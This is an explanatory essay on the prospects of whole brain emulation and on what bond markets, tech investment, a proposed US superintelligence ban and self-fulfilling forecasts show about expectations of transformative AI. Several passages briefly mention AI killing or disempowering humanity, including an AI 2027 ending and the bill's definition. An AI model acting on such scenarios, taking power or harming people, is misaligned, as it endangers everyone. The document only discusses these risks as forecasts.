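Headlines about simulated human brains are easy to misread. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (September 2026), in *CerebroSim*, described a simulation on a Chinese supercomputer that matches the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Its wiring comes from MRI scans, which divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. The scans show roughly how strongly the blocks connect, and within those limits the program chooses the individual connections and their strengths at random. The model therefore contains nobody's memories, and it can't learn because its connections never change.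 It may help doctors study epilepsy, which is one of its purposes.

The same caution applies to the simulated mouse cortex described in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. That model has about nine million neurons in much finer detail and ran on Fugaku in Japan, one of the world's fastest computers. These projects show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the field, identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of good experimental data.

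#### The cost of a human brain

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary that gives these figures also projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to roughly $100 billion.

Much of that projection depends on AI taking over the checking. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human checking would add $7–21 billion. AI is good at this work and improving, so the checking could soon become cheap.

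Slicing and photographing will not speed up as easily. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that scanning a human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A newer method swells the tissue so that the connections are visible under ordinary microscopes. With better optics, it might take 16,000 microscope-years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes. The post's author worked out many of its estimates with Anthropic's Claude.

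The scan would also have to capture how the brain changes. Most current models have fixed connections, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. The rules by which connections strengthen or fade depend on hormones, sleep, drugs and genes, and researchers can't observe them operating across a living brain. The post describes this as the critical uncertainty.

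Nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain either. A campaign that runs a journal club with Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, offers $100,000 for the first demonstration with a non-trivial memory. The prize was still unclaimed in December 2025. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains well enough to upload later, so he is relying on someone eventually learning to read memories from them.

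Experts estimate that human brain emulation is decades away. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put simulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish brains three to eight years away and the human brain "a few decades" away. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) sets a working digital twin of the human brain as a twenty-year goal. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that gave about a 50% chance of human brain emulation by 2064. These are rough judgements, and the twenty-year figure is a goal rather than a forecast. They also assume ordinary funding. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a budget like an AI company's could bring the dates forward considerably.

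### Would it still be you?

Every currently foreseeable method of copying a whole human brain would destroy the original. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation must therefore believe that the copy will be the same person. David Chalmers described this problem in his 2010 paper on the singularity.

If a scanner copied a person's brain without harming it, the original person would still be there, so the copy in the computer would seem to be someone else. Destroying the original afterwards would hardly turn the copy into that person.

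Chalmers also described a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Doctors replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. He seems to be the same man after the first month, and no later month makes a bigger change. After 100 months his brain is entirely electronic, yet he did not die in any one month. If he survives replacement over eight years, it is hard to explain why he wouldn't survive it over eight hours, and replacement that fast begins to look like an ordinary upload. Chalmers was most confident that a person would survive when the replacement is gradual.

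The argument resembles an old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which small steps that each look harmless still add up to a loss. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but once enough grains have been removed, the heap is gone.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs a centre on the future of AI and the mind, fears that people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you," she writes in a passage that Fortune reprints. That person could go on talking and remembering, so nobody else would notice the change either.

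Chalmers discusses replacing parts of the brain with parts that do the same job, whereas Schneider worries about parts that do much more. Someone could accept that a person would survive a like-for-like replacement and still doubt that anyone would survive the millionfold enhancement that Kurzweil wants.

Growing up is some evidence against Schneider. A person of fifty has little in common with the child they were at five, yet we don't say that the child died. But that change was slow, and most of the adult's thinking took place in the same brain throughout. Nothing in growing up resembles a computer taking over all but a millionth of a person's thinking. Philosophers have no agreed test for how much change a person can survive. Asking the survivor wouldn't settle the question, because they would claim to be the same person whether or not it was true.

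Errors in copying a brain raise a more practical worry about identity. The LessWrong post suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble someone after long-term drug use, recognisable but with altered moods and personality. Even a copy that was exact on the first day could drift from the original within weeks.

### Who would get it, and who wants it

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, asks who would own the computers that run uploaded people and who would be allowed onto them. Torres expects the rich to keep everyone else out, and argues that uploaded minds, which would have no bodies and could share memories, would be a new species rather than a continuation of ours.

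The prediction about the rich is less convincing than the question about ownership. Many expensive technologies, including mobile phones, became cheap because companies earn more from billions of customers than from a few thousand. But customers would depend completely on the company providing the technology. More than 350 people had retinal implants from the American firm Second Sight when it stopped supporting them around 2020. When some of the implants failed, their users lost the sight they had gained. An uploaded person could lose everything if their provider went bankrupt.

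Most Americans don't want a brain implant to enhance their thinking. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and about a fifth said they would want an implant themselves. But roughly three quarters favoured using such implants to help paralysed people move.

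The Pew survey is five years old, and Neuralink had no human patients at the time. People often reject a hypothetical technology and accept it once their friends have it. But Pew's respondents were considering a chip that works as promised, and most still turned it down. A fifth of American adults would be more than 50 million people, so a company could have a very large market without majority support.

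### Where merging appears in forecasts

In some older accounts, people merge with machines before AI surpasses them. Vinge listed merging as one of the routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and Robin Hanson's 2016 book The Age of Em describes an economy of emulated workers that arrives before other kinds of AI reach human level. So far, other kinds of AI have advanced faster than brain emulation, and they now prove famous theorems while the worm emulation is still unfinished.

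Emulations would also need far more chips than the AI systems they would compete with. The LessWrong post estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 leading AI chips, mainly to hold all its connections in memory. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's compute alone could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. Both figures are very rough, but a hundredfold error in either would not close the gap.

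Recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly leave out merging with machines. The models from METR and the AI Futures Project include compute and research labour but not enhanced human brains. This is a reasonable simplification for forecasts of the next few years, because an implant that lets someone type 40 words a minute won't speed up AI research.

In forecasts that include merging, it usually comes after superintelligence. According to the LessWrong post, if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulating a human brain would take at least six more months, and quite possibly over a year, even with unlimited automated help. Chemicals need weeks to work through the tissue, and a careful team would want to copy a mouse, and perhaps a monkey, before risking a person. In one ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone, and robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies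 for study or possible revival. Nobody has chosen to be copied or gained any control from it.

A merger could still come first if governments held back AI for decades while neuroscience continued. According to the post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, such a scenario is unlikely but accounts for most of the value of investing in emulation now.

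## What markets, investment and laws reveal about expectations

People who lend, borrow and invest risk money on what they expect, so their behaviour helps check what they tell pollsters. Bond prices suggest that investors as a group don't think explosive growth or human extinction is likely within ten years, though they could still see a modest chance of either. Technology companies are spending enormous sums on AI, but that spending makes sense if they expect AI to be profitable, with or without a singularity.

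### What interest rates should do

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people have little reason to save now if they expect to be many times richer, or dead, in ten years. If many people came to expect either, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer lenders a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

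The standard formula for this is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The letter γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1.5. The real rate is then 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4% if people expect 2% growth, and 16% if they expect 10% growth.

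Economists disagree about γ, and Chow and colleagues mention a range of 0.5 to 5. The table shows the real rate for three values of γ, with ρ held at 1%. Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% a year to define transformative AI.

| Expected growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 46% |

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. The ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is less than half the table's lowest figure for 10% growth. The formula is too rough to distinguish expected growth of 2% from 4%, but investors confident of 10% or 30% growth throughout the next decade would demand a far higher yield.

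Real yields have risen this year, but AI may not be the main reason. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and late September was in real rates rather than in compensation for inflation. In August the government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such a sale in nearly 25 years. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the year's rise mostly to an inflation shock. Real yields were also high in October 2001, when a sale brought 3.465% and hardly any investors were thinking about superintelligence.

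AI may have contributed to higher interest rates in a more ordinary way. In an interview recorded in March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Such borrowing raises rates even if the lenders expect nothing unusual from AI.

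#### How large a chance could bond prices hide?

The formula applies when investors are certain about growth, but most people who take the singularity seriously give it a probability. Suppose a ten-year bond will pay $100 after inflation and would normally yield 1%, so it costs about $90.50 today. If investors see a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before the bond matures, or make everyone so rich that $100 is worthless to them, they will pay only 80% as much, about $72.40. That raises the yield to 3.3%. A 50% chance would raise it to 8.3%.

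With those assumptions, the actual yield of 2.91% corresponds to a chance of about 17%. Investors probably think the chance is much smaller, since inflation worries and government borrowing also affect yields. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. If such an explosion would soon make savings pointless, the yield is clearly too low for investors as a group to share his view. It is much harder to rule out that they share Ege Erdil's estimate of 20%.

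Longer bonds are less informative about this kind of risk because they spread it over more years. On a 30-year bond, the same 20% chance would add only about three quarters of a percentage point to the yield.

### Reasons why rates might not rise

Chow and colleagues support their argument with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher long-term real interest rates tended to precede periods of faster growth. They found a similar link between interest rates and growth forecasts across 89 countries. All of this evidence comes from ordinary economies, where growth differs by a few percentage points, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave before explosive growth.

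The theory also has exceptions, and Chow and colleagues describe several of them. If AI creates desirable new things to buy, an extra dollar could stay valuable even to people who are already rich. Someone who expects AI to offer an expensive cure for ageing in 2040, for example, has a good reason to save for it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone equally won't make them save less. People who fear that AI will leave them poor may also save more, even if they expect the average person to get rich. None of these exceptions applies to people who expect extinction, since nobody would be left to use the savings.

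Another objection is that few investors believe in a coming explosion, and those who do can't easily move the market. A believer could try to borrow for thirty years at today's rate and spend the money now, but banks lend against current income, not income expected from a singularity. A professional investor could bet that bond prices will fall. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 3% to 6%, its price would drop by 58%, and the investor would make a large profit. But the price drops only when other investors change their minds. If that takes eight years, the believer may run out of money or clients first, and if it happens just before human extinction, the believer will have no time to spend the profit.

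Chow and colleagues first made their argument in a January 2023 blog post, which left open whether advanced AI is further away than many AI researchers think or the market is badly wrong. Bond markets usefully summarize what investors believe. Investors have strong reasons to get ordinary forecasts right, but weaker reasons to correctly forecast an event after which money might not matter. Low yields are therefore better evidence of what investors expect than of how far away advanced AI is.

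### Bond yields when new AI models come out

If investors take explosive growth or extinction seriously, news about AI should move bond prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points and were still lower about six weeks later. Much of the fall came before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had already seen the models.

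They then sorted the releases by how the forecast date for AGI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The clear falls in yields came around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. The simple theory predicts the opposite if investors respond to faster AI progress by expecting faster growth.

To check whether the pattern could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured yields around those. They also kept the real release dates and shifted the yield data in time. For windows of 15 trading days on either side, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the random dates gave a 4% probability of a result this extreme by chance, and the shifted data gave 8%. With windows of 30 days, the figures were 13% and 15%. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that brought AGI closer, with probabilities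 of 0.7% and 3% in the shorter windows. Yields probably did change around these releases, but 30 events in three years is a small sample.

In the simplest economic model, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and an end to scarcity, because either would make bonds worthless. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that estimate would add up to 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising the estimate between releases, investors must have put the chance at 2.9% a year or more before ChatGPT came out, which is hard to believe.

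Andrews and Farboodi also find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares. The people who buy bonds would then expect to be poorer, and would save more, even if the economy as a whole grew faster.
- The gains from AI may go to rich households, which save a larger share of their money and so lend more.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

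The result is harder to interpret because neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear pattern around the same dates. A release that taught investors something important about AI should move Nvidia's share price, although share prices are so volatile that they could hide a modest effect. The choice of releases also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed ones.

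The study is reasonable evidence that investors connect AI with the future of the whole economy, but it can't show whether they expect that future to be better or worse.

### Three trillion dollars

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Sarma and colleagues contrast today's spending with the AI boom of the 1980s, when the most ambitious single project received about $500 million over a decade.

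Spending on this scale shows that the companies expect AI to earn a great deal, but not that they expect a singularity. If they spend the full $3 trillion on assets that last ten years and want a 10% annual return, they would need to earn about $490 billion a year above their running costs, or roughly 0.4% of world output. That is a huge sum for five companies, but the world economy could supply it while growing at its usual 3%.

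AI can also be profitable without adding much to economic growth, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in a footnote to *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their study. If a company pays $45,000 for an AI service to do work that used to cost $50,000, the seller collects $45,000 but the company saves only $5,000. Halperin thinks something like the late 1990s is quite possible, with a surge in economic growth and very fast-growing AI companies, but nothing close to 30% economic growth in the next five years.

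Sarma and colleagues give two more reasons not to treat the spending as a forecast. A company may spend because it can't risk letting a rival get there first, even if it doubts that anyone will. The largest technology companies also have few other attractive uses for so much money. Some of the contracts suggest that the companies don't expect a singularity soon, since a 30-year lease would be odd to sign if you expected the economy to be unrecognisable in five years.

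Some evidence points the other way. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which the spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies that companies expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. The result depends partly on forecasts from an industry that needs investors.

### What households do

The economists in this debate offer models and anecdotes about households, not records of what households have done. Halperin says people in San Francisco are changing careers and building organisations because they expect another industrial revolution soon. But these people are a small and unusual group, and many are paid to work on AI.

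Economic theories differ on whether people who expect transformative AI should save more or less. Chow and colleagues argue that they save less. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that save more to own a larger share of the wealth AI creates. Interest rates rise in both accounts, reaching between 10% and 16% in Maresca's model.

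In a good study, researchers would ask the same people about superintelligence every year and compare their answers with their bank records, pension contributions and choice of courses. They would also have to separate expectations of superintelligence from more ordinary worries, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician or builds up savings may only expect AI to take over accounting work.

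### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that treats superintelligence as a real prospect. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set safety rules
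- have that agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The summary's definition is much broader than the usual one. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Most writers would call that AGI, and some would say it already exists. The definition also separately covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

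The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support unclear when Sanders announced it. Axios took the announcement as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Such a ban would directly target the process in Good's 1965 argument.

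A politician can support such a ban without expecting superintelligence. A 5% chance of great enough harm could justify a law, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Supporters may also have other reasons to restrain AI companies. In March Sanders had introduced a bill, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), to stop construction of new data centres until Congress protects the public from AI's dangers. Someone worried about electricity prices could support that bill.

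### Forecasts that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study a similar process in technology. One of them, Harro van Lente, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once funders and companies accept that a technology is coming, engineers have to deliver it, and their rivals can't safely ignore it.

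Moore's law is the clearest case of a forecast influencing the work it predicted. It began as an observation about chips, and the semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its shared plans. Sarma and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The industry's published plans and Moore's account are good evidence that the forecast guided research. How much faster chips improved as a result is unknown, because there was no chip industry without the forecast to compare against.

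Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts of AGI to work in the same way, with optimistic ones attracting money and talent and pessimistic ones discouraging investment. This is plausible, and people like those Halperin describes say they act on such forecasts, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. The companies that make the boldest forecasts often spend the most, so it is hard to tell whether their forecasts attract money or they make the forecasts because they need it.

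A forecast may also move markets within days. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described companies replacing office workers with AI until consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin takes the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though the essay's economics didn't convince him, because someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. The timing alone doesn't prove that the essay caused the fall, but if it did, a forecast can move prices without being sound.

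Predictions can also prevent what they predict by prompting restraint. Von Foerster's population formula came with a proposal for smaller families, and families did become smaller, but there is no good reason to think the formula caused this. The proposed ban on superintelligence would be a stronger example if it passed and worked, since fear of superintelligence would have helped prevent it. Forecasts would still deserve only part of the credit, because Sanders's announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened.

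Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different policies or levels of investment. A forecaster could give one date if Congress bans superintelligence and another if it doesn't. Readers could then check the forecast whose condition was met.
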